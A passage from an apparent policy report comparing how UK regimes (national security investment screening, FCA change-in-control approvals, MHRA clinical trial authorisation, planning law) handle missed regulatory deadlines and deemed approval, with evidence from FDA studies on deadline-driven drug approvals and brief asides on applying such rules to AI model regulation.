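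A deal outside the 17 sectors does not need approval, so the parties could normally complete it once the assessment period had expired, unless an interim order prevented them. Under section 25, an interim order ends when the minister makes a final decision or revokes it, or on a date set in the order. The section does not list the end of the assessment period, so an order without an end date could outlast that period, although the minister must keep the order under review and consider requests to lift it.

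After a missed deadline, a deal stays on hold in the sectors where Parliament saw the most danger, but elsewhere it is usually free to go ahead. The rule works for share purchases because a statute can cancel a transfer of shares, but it could not undo the release of a model's weights.

### How long reviews take in practice

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, about 16% more than the year before. It finished the first review of 1,220, clearing 1,166 and calling in the other 54, or 4.4%, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). It also called in six deals that nobody had notified. Over the year it gave 44 final notifications, four for deals the parties had abandoned. It made nine final orders, eight imposing conditions and one prohibiting a deal.

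The table gives median times in working days. "Counted" days leave out the pauses under section 24, and "elapsed" days include them.

| Step | Legal limit | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt to acceptance, mandatory notifications | None | 7 | 11 |
| Receipt to acceptance, voluntary notifications | None | 8 | 13 |
| Acceptance to clearance or call-in, mandatory notifications | 30 | 29 | 29 |
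| Call-in to final notification, counted | 75, plus any voluntary period | 24 | 24 |
| Call-in to final notification, elapsed | None | 40 | 47 |
| Call-in to final order, counted | 75, plus any voluntary period | 70 | 69 |
| Call-in to final order, elapsed | None | 100 | 97 |

Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions* gives the last figure as 90 rather than 97, but Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) and other law firms' summaries give 97. There were only nine final orders in the year, so one or two unusual cases could change the median a lot.

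The minister met the 30-day limit in every case, even though the Act attaches no penalty to missing it. The stage before it, which has no time limit, became much slower. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that acceptance took an average of four working days in 2022-23, compared with 11 now. A 46% rise in workload over two years could explain the delay, although it did not slow the stage with a legal limit. At the end of the year, 78 notifications were still waiting for acceptance or rejection, up from 33.

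The government had a target of five working days for acceptance. It removed the target from its guidance the day after it published the annual report, as A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* points out. The government says it is taking steps to reduce the delay.

A typical mandatory notification that raises no concerns now takes about 40 working days from filing to clearance, and more than a quarter of that time passes before the review period starts. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) estimates that such deals take three weeks longer than when the regime began. Judging by the medians, the increase is smaller, about eight working days since 2022-23.

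Pauses matter most after a call-in. Deals that the minister called in and eventually cleared took a median of 24 counted days but 47 elapsed days, so the parties typically waited about twice as long as the statutory count. The minister used the additional period in only 18 of 60 cases, of which seven ended in a final order and five in a final notification. Dechert sees this limited use as a possible sign that the government is more confident of finishing within the initial period. Paul, Weiss reports that the government is also making more use of information requests. Because these pause the clock, they would keep reviews within the initial period without the minister having to meet the higher test for using the additional period.

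The regime holds up many harmless deals to find a few dangerous ones. Five of the nine final orders concerned deals that the buyers had failed to notify or had notified only after completion. Of the other four, Norton Rose Fulbright attributes three to mandatory notifications and one to a voluntary notification. These numbers probably understate what the hold achieves, because some buyers may avoid risky deals that they would have to notify. Goodwin mentions that possibility, but also suggests that the regime may catch too many deals.

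### Court challenges about timing

One challenge to a final order raised a time limit that applies to the start of the process. FTDI Holding, a company ultimately owned by Chinese state-backed funds, bought 80.2% of a British semiconductor business. The minister called in the completed deal on 22 November 2023 and ordered the company to sell its stake on 5 November 2024, according to the High Court's *R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) and CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*.

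FTDI Holding argued that the call-in had come more than six months after the minister became aware of the deal. A case officer in the Investment Security Unit had received information about it in 2022 while working on a different transaction. The minister replied that only his own awareness counted. Ashurst reports that the court rejected this narrow view, but the company still lost. The court agreed that the government had given inadequate reasons for the order but did not consider this enough to overturn it, as Macfarlanes' *Who knew what and when* explains.

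The assessment in that case lasted about 240 working days, more than three times the 75 that the minister can take without the buyer's agreement. The rest must have come from pauses, voluntary periods or both, since the Act allows no other extra time. The buyer already owned the company, so the review did not delay its purchase, but a review of that length would have delayed a planned deal by almost a year.

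LetterOne, an investment group, brought the other challenge to reach judgment after the government ordered it to sell Upp, a broadband start-up. LetterOne relied at least partly on the Human Rights Act, according to the High Court judgment, *L1T FM Holdings UK*, as published by vLex. The Court of Appeal ruled on the case in November 2025. As far as public summaries show, no court has decided what happens when a minister lets the first review or the assessment period expire without a decision.

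## Financial Conduct Authority approvals: where silence counts as consent and where it does not

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms, from investment managers to payment companies. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a buyer needs the FCA's approval to take control of an authorised firm, and a new firm needs its permission to start regulated business. If the FCA misses its deadline, the law normally treats a purchase as approved, but a new firm still cannot start. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, follows the same rules in the cases it decides.

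### Buying an authorised firm

A buyer usually needs approval before acquiring 10% of a firm's shares or votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence over its management, according to the FCA's *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (2024). The FCA's *Change in control* warns that going ahead without approval is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The deal is therefore on hold from the start, as is a notifiable deal under the National Security and Investment Act.

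The buyer applies by sending a *section 178 notice*. The regulator must acknowledge a complete notice within two working days. Section 189 then gives it 60 working days to act, starting on the day of the acknowledgement. The regulator must tell the buyer in writing what date the period ends, and must do so again if a pause moves that date.

Under the deemed approval rule in section 189(6), the regulator "is treated as having approved the acquisition" if the 60 days, plus any pause, run out before it has notified the buyer of an unconditional approval, given a *warning notice*, or "informed the section 178 notice-giver that the section 178 notice is incomplete". A warning notice proposes to block the purchase or attach conditions to it.

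The FCA can prevent deemed approval by issuing a warning notice, which is a proposal rather than a final decision. Any conditions the FCA proposes take effect at once on an interim basis. The FCA then issues a final *decision notice*, which the buyer can challenge before a tribunal, but section 189 sets no deadline for issuing it. A buyer whom the FCA intends to refuse may therefore wait well beyond 60 working days for a decision to challenge.

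Unlike merging firms after a missed Phase 1 deadline, a buyer with a deemed approval has a real clearance, apparently without conditions. The buyer would have no approval letter to show a lender, but it could show the FCA's letter giving the expiry date and explain that the FCA had sent no notice by then.

A mistaken approval is also less dangerous here than in some other fields, because the FCA still supervises the firm and can object at any time to an existing owner it finds unsuitable.

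Special rules apply to failing banks. The Bank of England can direct the FCA to shorten its assessment of a buyer as far as is reasonably practicable. Section 189 also makes an exception to deemed approval for cases under section 190A, which a 2016 order on bank recovery and resolution added.

### One pause, with a maximum length

Under section 190, the regulator can ask the buyer in writing for any further information it needs to complete its assessment. The first request stops the clock until the information arrives, for up to 20 working days, or up to 30 if the buyer is based or regulated outside the United Kingdom and Gibraltar or is not subject to certain kinds of financial supervision. The regulator can make further requests, but they do not stop the clock.

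The regulator must make its request by the 50th working day. If it waits until then, it will have about ten working days left when the clock restarts. It has good reason to put all its questions in the first request.

The longest possible assessment is 80 working days, or 90 if the higher cap applies to the buyer. A buyer cannot extend it by never answering. Once the pause reaches its cap, the regulator must work with the information it has, and it can still give a warning notice. Pauses in merger and national security reviews have no cap, but those reviews do not end in deemed approval either.

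### A purchase from notice to expiry

In this invented example, a British investment firm wants to buy an authorised broker in 2027 and notifies the FCA. The FCA finds the notice incomplete, lists the missing papers a few days later, and receives them quickly. It acknowledges the complete notice two weeks after the buyer first wrote. The dates follow the English calendar.

| Date | Event | Working days counted |
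|---|---|---|
| 18 May | The buyer sends its notice | 0 |
| 1 June | The FCA acknowledges a complete notice | 1 |
| 13 July | The FCA asks about the buyer's debts, and the clock stops | 30 |
| 9 August | The pause reaches its limit of 20 working days | 30 |
| 10 August | The count resumes, although the buyer has not answered | 31 |
| 24 August | The buyer answers | 41 |
| 21 September | The assessment period expires | 60 |

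If the FCA has given neither kind of notice by the end of 21 September, the buyer can complete the purchase the next day. It will have waited 18 weeks, whereas 60 working days normally take 12. The buyer's slow answer added four weeks to the wait, but the FCA also lost time, because its assessment period was running during the last ten working days before the answer arrived.

### Declaring the notice incomplete

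The buyer in the example depends on the FCA to start the clock, because the FCA decides whether a notice is complete. Its guidance says that the information must be there "to a satisfactory level for the purposes of commencing the assessment". An official who is short of time and knows that silence will become an approval can stop the 60 days from starting by finding the notice incomplete.

The Act requires the FCA to tell the buyer about an incomplete notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The FCA aims to do so within two working days and to confirm in writing what is missing within ten. Neither section 189 nor section 190 limits how long a notice can remain incomplete. The FCA also encourages buyers to discuss complex purchases with it before giving notice, and it may ask for draft documents. These discussions can prevent gaps in the notice, but no statutory clock covers the time they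 take, as with pre-notification in merger control.

An acknowledgement does not fully protect the buyer either. According to the guidance, the FCA may later decide that the information is incomplete, especially if new facts emerge or the terms of the purchase change. If it tells the buyer so before the deadline, even on day 59, the purchase is not deemed approved. Section 189 does not specify what then happens to the count, but a fresh acknowledgement would presumably start a new 60 days.

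If the FCA had done this on 13 July instead of using its pause, and had acknowledged the notice again when the missing information arrived on 24 August, the new deadline would have been 16 November, eight weeks later than in the table. The FCA would also still have had its one pause available. A regulator of AI models could defeat a deemed-approval rule in the same way, unless the law limited both the time it could take to accept a filing and its power to reopen that acceptance.

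Omar Salem, a lawyer at Linklaters, complains that the regulators already treat completeness this way. He argues that a notice should count as complete once it substantively meets the published requirements. In his experience, the FCA and PRA often call such notices incomplete because they have further questions, and rarely use the statutory pause that Parliament provided for asking them. Salem says he knows of no official guidance on completeness, so he was probably writing before the FCA issued its guidance in November 2024.

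The guidance does not resolve Salem's complaint, because "satisfactory" can mean either that the buyer has answered every question on the form or that its answers are good enough to assess. Salem has the better argument on the structure of the Act, because if any unanswered question made a notice incomplete, the regulator would have little need for a pause to ask for information "necessary to complete its assessment". The FCA can reply that it has only one pause and a fixed deadline, so it cannot sensibly start the assessment period when a notice contains too little information.

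*The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026), an opinion piece, argues more bluntly that calling an application "incomplete" has become a convenient way to gain time, whether or not the delay is warranted. Salem's earlier account does not count cases, and a lawyer who advises on financial regulation probably sees more of the difficult applications than the easy ones.

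The median change-in-control case took 40 days between April and June 2025, according to FCA figures reported by Financial Institutions News (2025). The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q2 2025/26*, which covers the following quarter, counts calendar days from receipt of the notice, even if it is incomplete, and includes time spent waiting for missing information. The statutory limit of 60 working days is at least 84 calendar days. If the FCA measured both quarters in the same way, half of all cases finished in less than half the statutory limit.

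That is good evidence about the typical case, but a median is weak evidence about the slowest ones. The FCA asks for less information in the simpler notices, such as those for reorganisations within a group and small stakes held by fund managers. A private equity buyer with a complicated structure could wait months for an acknowledgement without affecting the median. The rare use of the statutory pause is also ambiguous, because a case that takes six weeks may never need one.

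It is unclear whether the FCA has ever approved a purchase by default. Salem gives no example, and he cites FCA figures showing that it dealt with all change-in-control applications within the statutory time, which would mean that none was deemed approved in the period they covered. Between April and June 2025, the FCA decided 11 applications after the deadline, all in one category, and blamed operational issues. If these were purchases of control, the buyers would have had approval before the FCA decided, unless it had told them that their notices were incomplete. The applicants would only have waited longer if the category was one without deemed approval.

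### Authorising a new firm

A firm that wants to start regulated business applies for permission under the Act. Section 55V requires the regulator to decide within six months of receiving a completed application. The regulator can decide an incomplete application if it thinks that appropriate, and must decide one within 12 months of receiving it. The six-month limit falls to three months if the application concerns only insurance distribution, such as selling policies. If one regulator needs the other's consent, both must decide within the same period.

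Under section 55V, silence counts as neither approval nor refusal, so an applicant that has heard nothing by month 13 can only wait, withdraw the application or perhaps go to court.

Under section 55V, however, the 12 months run from receipt of the incomplete application, so the regulator cannot extend the statutory limit indefinitely by asking for more documents. Sections 189 and 190 give the buyer of an existing firm a stronger right once the clock starts, but no comparable protection if it never does.

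The protection for new firms may be weaker in practice. According to Salem and Borley, the FCA also claims that it can treat an application without certain "minimum information" as not received. On that view, even the 12-month limit for incomplete applications would not start to run, because it also depends on receipt.

The different defaults have a plausible justification. A firm that is being bought has already met the FCA's conditions, so the remaining question is whether its new owner is suitable. If a new firm were authorised by default, it could begin taking customers' money before anyone had judged its finances or management. Delaying a purchase also affects the seller, and the contract may expire, whereas delaying a new firm's application usually holds up only its own launch, although that can ruin a start-up paying staff it cannot use.

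The Treasury is also trying to reduce the harm from slow decisions by working with the FCA on provisional licences for early-stage firms. These would presumably let a start-up do some business before full authorisation, without treating the FCA's silence as consent.

### Shorter deadlines that are not yet law

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed shortening several statutory deadlines. The FCA announced the shorter deadlines that year in a package that also contained voluntary targets. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy* (2026), published in May, confirmed the changes and added some related applications. The changes also cover *senior managers*, who need the regulator's individual approval before they take the most senior jobs in a firm.

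| Application | Current limit | Planned limit |
|---|---|---|
| New firm or change to a firm's permission, complete | 6 months | 4 months |
| New firm or change to a firm's permission, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months |
| The same for insurance distribution only, complete | 3 months | 3 months |
| The same for insurance distribution only, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months |
| Senior manager | 3 months | 2 months |

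The Treasury's plan does not change the 60-working-day deadline for decisions on buying control of a firm. But it would let ministers amend the plan's deadlines by secondary legislation, for example to shorten them further if technology speeds up the regulators' work.

The new limits are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which began in the House of Lords in May 2026. It had moved to the Commons by September and was still there on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). Baker McKenzie advises firms to plan around the current limits until the changes are final (*United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines*, 2026). Even after the Bill becomes law, most of its provisions will start only on dates the Treasury chooses (Simmons & Simmons, *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*).

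The FCA has begun reporting its performance against the new limits anyway. Its *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* covers January to March 2026. Across three groups of applications, the FCA decided 92.3% to 98.1% on time under the new limits, compared with 98.4% to 99.9% under the old ones. But it decided only 59.3% of applications from new consumer investment firms within the new limits, and the median application from these firms took 241 days. The median for new firms of all kinds was already under four months in April to June 2025, at 111 days.

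These results would be more alarming for the FCA if silence counted as consent, because some consumer investment firms would have gained permission before it finished checking them. As things stand, a late decision mostly affects its performance statistics. *Regulating existing businesses 2025/26* reports that the FCA decided 98.1% of firms' requests to cancel their permissions within the deadline, and counts this as meeting its target. But section 55V, which also covers cancellations, requires the FCA to decide every application in time.

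Of the respondents that answered the Treasury's question about shortening the deadlines, 97% were in favour. Only one opposed the change, arguing that shorter deadlines would put speed before thoroughness. Several firms and trade bodies wanted the new limits to be "true deadlines, rather than targets", but the Treasury's response does not add deemed approval or state any other penalty for lateness.

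For senior managers, pauses may matter as much as the time limit itself. In June, two Conservative peers, Baroness Neville-Rolfe and Lord Altrincham, tabled an amendment that would let the FCA stop the clock only once on each application. The FCA would have to request everything it needed at that point, as far as reasonably practicable, and later questions would not stop the clock again. Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026-27* (2026) lists no decision on the amendment, but that record dates from before the Lords' committee stage. The amendment resembles section 190 but sets no maximum length for the pause, so a candidate who was slow to answer could still wait much longer than two months.

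## Clinical trials and medicines: defaults graded by risk, and what deadlines do to safety

Anyone who wants to test a medicine on people in Britain needs two approvals, one from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and one from a research ethics committee. Until April 2026, the MHRA's silence could count as its approval, but only for trials of ordinary medicines. Trials of riskier products could not start until the MHRA gave written permission.

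### Silence under the 2004 Regulations

Under regulation 18 of *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, the MHRA had 30 calendar days from receiving a valid request to accept it, accept it with conditions or give its grounds for refusing. If it did none of these, the trial was "to be treated as authorised". After a refusal, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) had 14 days to send an amended request, or longer if the MHRA allowed it. The MHRA then had until 60 days after the original request to respond, and if it did not, the trial was again treated as authorised.

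The MHRA could not stop this clock. If it raised objections on day 30 and the sponsor took 14 days to answer, the MHRA had about 16 days left to consider the answer.

Part 3 of the Regulations, *Authorisation for Clinical Trials and Ethics Committee Opinion*, set different rules for other products:

| Product in the trial | Limit for the first decision | Limit for an amended request | If the MHRA was silent |
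|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medicines | 30 days | Day 60 | Authorised |
| Biological products and some unlicensed biotechnology products | 30 days | Day 60 | Not authorised |
| Gene and cell therapies, tissue-engineered products, genetically modified organisms | 30 days, or 120 with expert advice | Day 90, or day 180 with expert advice | Not authorised |
| Cell therapies using animal cells | None | None | Not authorised |

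The MHRA could also move an ordinary trial into the second group by telling the sponsor, within seven days of receiving the request, that the medicine had "special characteristics" and that the trial therefore needed written authorisation. This let officials prevent deemed approval of a worrying trial before they had finished their review.

That power mattered because the categories depended mainly on how a medicine was made, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A conventional chemical that nobody had taken before fell into the first group unless the MHRA acted within the week.

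Deemed authorisation alone was never enough to start a trial, because the ethics committee also had to give a favourable opinion. The committee normally had 60 days, its clock stopped while it waited for information, and a failure to reply did not count as approval. A buyer with deemed approval from the Financial Conduct Authority needs no such second opinion from outside the regulator.

The rules for changing a trial already under way were similar. If the MHRA did not object to a substantial amendment within 35 days, the sponsor could go ahead as far as the MHRA was concerned. If the sponsor revised a rejected change to the trial's protocol to meet the objections, the MHRA and the ethics committee each had 14 days to object again. This was the only case in which the committee's silence also counted as consent.

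### The backlog of 2023

The MHRA fell far behind in 2022 and 2023. The wait for a first response in trials involving patients more than doubled between June 2022 and March 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Euro Roundup*. *FOI 23/271* (2023), the MHRA's answer to a freedom of information request, shows that the agency received 651 valid applications in the nine months to 26 April 2023, approved 252 and rejected 14. Another 346 had no final decision.

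New arrivals can explain roughly a fifth of those 346, because the MHRA was receiving only about 72 valid applications a month. Others may have been waiting for the sponsor to answer questions.

*MHRA releases its CTA application performance metrics* (Eckford, 2023) reported that by July the average first review took 119 days for trials in patients and about 51 days for trials in healthy volunteers. Amendments took an average of 95 days, against a limit of 35. MHRA's *FOI 23/343* (2023), a response to another information request that summer, counted 311 applications awaiting assessment. The slowest review since January had taken 237 days, nearly eight times the limit for a first response.

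The MHRA blamed higher demand, poor applications and reduced capacity. In a later answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, a minister put more weight on the loss of experienced staff and the time needed to train new staff.

On the wording of regulation 18, many of these trials should not have been waiting for the MHRA. The sponsor of an ordinary trial could lawfully begin if it had a favourable ethics opinion and had heard nothing from the MHRA by the deadline. This rule was in force in April 2022 and remained so until its replacement took effect in 2026.

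It is unclear whether any sponsor did. The MHRA cited regulation 18 as the source of its 30-day limit, but described the 346 applications as pending and did not mention that some might already be authorised. Public reports do not show any sponsor announcing that it was starting a trial by default.

A sponsor had good reasons to hesitate before relying on a deemed approval. If it had put its medicine in the wrong category, it would have been running an unauthorised trial. Hospitals and insurers would probably have wanted a letter from the MHRA. From January 2022 sponsors also had to apply to the MHRA and the ethics committee together, so a sponsor waiting for a joint answer may not have had the ethics opinion it needed. A deemed approval gives little protection against delay if sponsors are afraid to use it, and for most of them the practical choices were to wait, withdraw or run the trial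 in another country.

The MHRA cleared the backlog mainly by adding staff. It moved assessors from other teams, recruited more and changed its processes, according to minutes of its July 2023 board meeting (MHRA, *Agenda for Board Meeting Held in Public*, 2023). A senior official told the board he was very confident of meeting the statutory limits from 1 September.

The MHRA issued first opinions on 320 new applications in August, compared with 38 in July, according to its *Performance Metrics Assessment of Clinical Trial Authorisation Applications and Substantial Amendments* (2023). It also assessed 775 amendments, up from 363. A first opinion can be a list of objections, so the 320 opinions were not all approvals.

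The improvement lasted. In a February 2024 answer to a *Parliamentary Written Question*, a minister claimed that the MHRA had completed every assessment within 30 days since the previous September. The MHRA's own later study, carried out with University of Liverpool researchers and covering more than 4,600 applications and amendments, found that it had met that limit for 99% of new applications, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025).

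Extra staff may not explain all the gain, because in August 2023 the MHRA also began matching the depth of its reviews to each trial's risk. In October it started a fast track for the lowest-risk trials, which it expected to cover about 20% of new applications, according to its *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*. Sponsors using the fast track could get approval in 14 days.

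Licences to sell medicines were late as well. In December 2023 the MHRA was taking an average of 333 days to decide on established medicines, against a limit of 210, and 1,167 applications were overdue. It cleared this backlog only in December 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*.

### The rules since April 2026

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* took effect on 28 April 2026 and removed deemed approval. Every trial, and every substantial change to one, now needs a written notice.

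| Step | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the request is valid | No separate limit | 7 days from submission |
| First decision, ordinary trial | 30 days from receipt of a valid request | 30 days from the notice that the request is valid |
| Sponsor's reply to objections | 14 days, extendable | 60 days, extendable |
| Final decision | Day 60 from the original request | 10 days from the sponsor's reply |
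| If the MHRA is silent | Authorised | Not approved |
| If the sponsor does not reply | Rejected | Rejected |

A sponsor that uses all its time could now wait 107 days for a final decision, but the MHRA and the ethics committee would use only 47 of them. Giving the sponsor its own period also removes an oddity of the old rules, which left the MHRA less time to read a sponsor's answer the longer the sponsor took to send it.

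The Regulations set a seven-day limit on checking a request, which several other regimes lack. But the Regulations state no penalty for missing that limit, and the 30 days still do not begin until the notice goes out.

The authorities must "take all reasonable steps" to give notice within the period, which is a weaker duty than a fixed deadline. The UK government's *Consultation on legislative proposals for clinical trials* (2023) had promised a maximum of 30 days for the first review and 10 for the final decision. If another backlog delayed a trial application, the sponsor would have no deemed approval. If the sponsor went to court, the MHRA could argue that it had done what it reasonably could with its staff.

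The MHRA or the ethics committee can also add 90 days to the first review of any trial by consulting an expert committee. Either can do this whenever it considers it appropriate, without the sponsor's consent. In the government's consultation, 85% of those who answered supported longer reviews where the risks might be greater, but respondents wanted the government to define those risks very clearly, which it promised to do in guidance.

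The safest trials now receive automatic approval instead of relying on the regulator's silence. A sponsor can declare that its trial is *notifiable*, and the MHRA may then authorise it based on that declaration, without further assessment. The MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines notifiable trials* states that these applications will receive automatic authorisation. The ethics committee must still approve the trial.

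To qualify, a sponsor must have made reasonable enquiries and know of no significant safety concerns about the medicine. The trial must also meet one of three conditions:

- The medicine has a UK licence, and the trial uses it as licensed or in a way that established practice supports.
- The UK approved a trial of the same medicine for the same condition within the last two years, at a dose at least as high and for at least as long.
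- Regulators in the European Union, another European Economic Area country or the United States have assessed and approved the trial.

Trials involving children, pregnant or breastfeeding women, gene or cell therapies, or a medicine never before used in humans cannot qualify.

The new scheme sorts trials by risk much better than regulation 18 did. Under the old rule, a trial of an untested chemical could go ahead because officials were too busy to read the application. Now a trial can skip full review only if it meets published safety conditions, and its sponsor gets a document to show a hospital. Sponsors of trials in between are worse off, because their trials need a full review and they have lost the protection, however theoretical, of an automatic answer on day 31.

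### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The MHRA may have made worse decisions in August 2023, when it assessed eight times as many new applications as in July, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up of those trials. The best evidence on whether deadlines damage decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs in America.

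Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. The target was 12 months for a standard application, later cut to ten, and six months for a priority drug. The FDA can meet a target by rejecting the application or asking for more work, and the drug is not approved automatically if the agency misses one. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the agency has a strong interest in meeting its targets.

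Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They found that after the Act, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, looking at what went wrong once patients were taking them.

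| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

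Wide intervals also make a result sensitive to errors in the data. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA wrote to the journal that July to say there were such errors and to dispute the conclusion. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn replied with a further analysis and stood by their main finding. Moving one or two withdrawn drugs from one group to the other could change the first figure a great deal, so it is safer to treat the 2008 numbers as evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

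Later studies support that direction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012) again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. Its data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short discussion late in a review. Carpenter led both this study and the earlier one, so this was not a fully independent check.

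Downing and colleagues provide more independent evidence in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017). Of 222 new drugs and biological products, 71 had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety alert after approval. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to the deadline, after adjusting for other differences. But they were less than half as frequent among products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that speed alone was not the problem.

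Even informal deadlines may affect safety. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. They attribute this pattern to officials rushing to finish pending work before these dates. If so, abolishing a legal deadline might not stop the rush.

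All of these studies are observational. A drug with clear evidence may be approved early, while a doubtful one stays under review until the deadline approaches, and the doubtful drug would be more likely to cause safety problems whatever the timetable. The 2008 comparison group only partly addresses this problem, because it mixed drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably hard cases too, with easy ones approved early. The studies also count only the harm from drugs that reached the market, and leave out patients who would have suffered or died waiting for a good drug during a longer review.

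Since 2012, the FDA's ten-month target for a new type of drug has run from the end of a 60-day filing check, so reviewers have about a year from submission. Most of the drugs in the American studies reached the market under the earlier, tighter schedule.

Decisions probably bunch before deadlines at other regulators too. In British national security reviews, for example, the first decision on a mandatory notification typically comes just before the limit. This timing alone isn't evidence of bad decisions, and a missed danger in a takeover is much harder to detect than a drug withdrawal.

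Deadline pressure may also lead to different errors in different regimes. A rushed FDA reviewer can finish the case by approving the drug. British merger officials who are short of time at the end of Phase 1 have a reason to refer the deal to Phase 2, so the same pressure could make them too cautious.

The American studies provide even less evidence about deemed approval, because drugs were not automatically approved when the FDA missed its target dates. If a product would be approved unless an official responded in time, the official might approve doubtful applications to keep control of the conditions, refuse them for safety, or declare them incomplete. The MHRA worked under such a rule for more than two decades, but its published backlog figures do not separate the trials that could have been authorised by default from those that needed written approval.

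## Planning decisions and court rulings on missed deadlines

Under English planning law, if a council misses its deadline on an ordinary planning application, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. On some narrower questions, where national rules or an earlier permission already allow the development in principle, the work can go ahead if the council doesn't decide in time. Many other laws set a deadline for a public body without specifying what happens if the body misses it, so the courts have to work out what Parliament intended.

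### Late decisions on planning applications

A 2015 order sets the time limits for ordinary applications, and the government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*, lists them. The other periods in the table come from separate rules on smaller approvals.

| What the council must decide | Limit | If it does not decide in time |
|---|---|---|
| Major development | 13 weeks | The applicant can appeal, as after a refusal |
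| Development that needs an environmental impact assessment | 16 weeks | The same |
| Public service infrastructure, or the second stage of a two-stage permission | 10 weeks | The same |
| Most other development | 8 weeks | The same |
| Prior approval for many changes of use | 56 days | The change can go ahead |
| Whether a farm building needs prior approval | 28 days | The building can go ahead |
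| Details required by a planning condition | 8 weeks | Approved in some cases, if the applicant has given notice |

For an ordinary application, section 78 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* allows the applicant to appeal to the Secretary of State if the council has not given notice of a decision within the limit, or within a longer period the applicant has agreed to in writing. For the purposes of that appeal, "it shall be assumed that the authority decided to refuse the application in question".

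This is a mild form of deemed refusal, because the assumption of refusal matters only if the applicant appeals. The applicant can wait instead, and the council can still grant permission in week 20.

An applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State, who usually acts through a planning inspector, considers the whole application afresh and can grant permission. A court would normally just order a late regulator to decide. The government's target for deciding an appeal is 26 weeks.

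Councils can also disagree with applicants about whether the clock has started, because the limits apply only to valid applications. Estates Gazette reported a case in which Bath and North East Somerset District Council argued that only it could decide whether an application was valid. The court disagreed and held that an applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State on that question.

### Fee refunds and other pressure on councils

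A council must refund the planning fee if it has not decided a major application within 26 weeks, or any other application within 16 weeks, unless the applicant has appealed or agreed to a longer period. The refund is part of the *planning guarantee*, a government policy that the council's decision and any appeal should together take no longer than a year.

The refund costs the council money without giving anyone permission to build, so a deadline missed by an overworked planning officer does not lead to a bad building. But for a large developer, the fee may be small compared with the cost of six months' delay. A council can also avoid the refund by refusing the application in week 25. To stop applicants from exploiting the rule, the guidance also allows a council to refuse permission if an applicant deliberately causes delay and will not agree to an extension.

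The Secretary of State can designate a council that often decides applications late, and most applicants for the affected type of development can then apply directly to the Secretary of State instead. The test is the share of applications decided within the limit, and a decision within an agreed extension counts as on time. A council can therefore improve its figures by asking applicants for more time, and applicants may agree because they fear a refusal. A council can also be designated if too many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. These include deemed refusals, so a council cannot protect its record by leaving hard cases undecided.

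### When a council's silence gives permission

National planning rules permit some kinds of development, such as turning certain commercial buildings into homes. The developer may still need the council's *prior approval* on listed matters, such as flooding, noise or traffic. For many changes of use, the council has 56 days from receiving the application to tell the developer its decision. If it misses that deadline, the developer can begin.

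A council's failure to reply in time does not extend the national permission to projects outside it. In *Keenan v Woking Borough Council* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that a landowner could not rely on the council's missed deadline because his track had never qualified for the permission. A developer who proceeds without a reply therefore bears the risk of having misread the rules, much as the sponsor of a clinical trial did before April 2026.

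*Murrell v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2010) was a dispute over when a council's 28-day time limit began. The Murrells wanted to put up a farm building and asked the council whether they needed prior approval. The council treated their first submission as invalid and counted the 28 days from a later date. The Court of Appeal held that the first submission had contained everything the rules required. The 28 days had therefore started when the council received it and ended before the council replied, so the Murrells had their permission.

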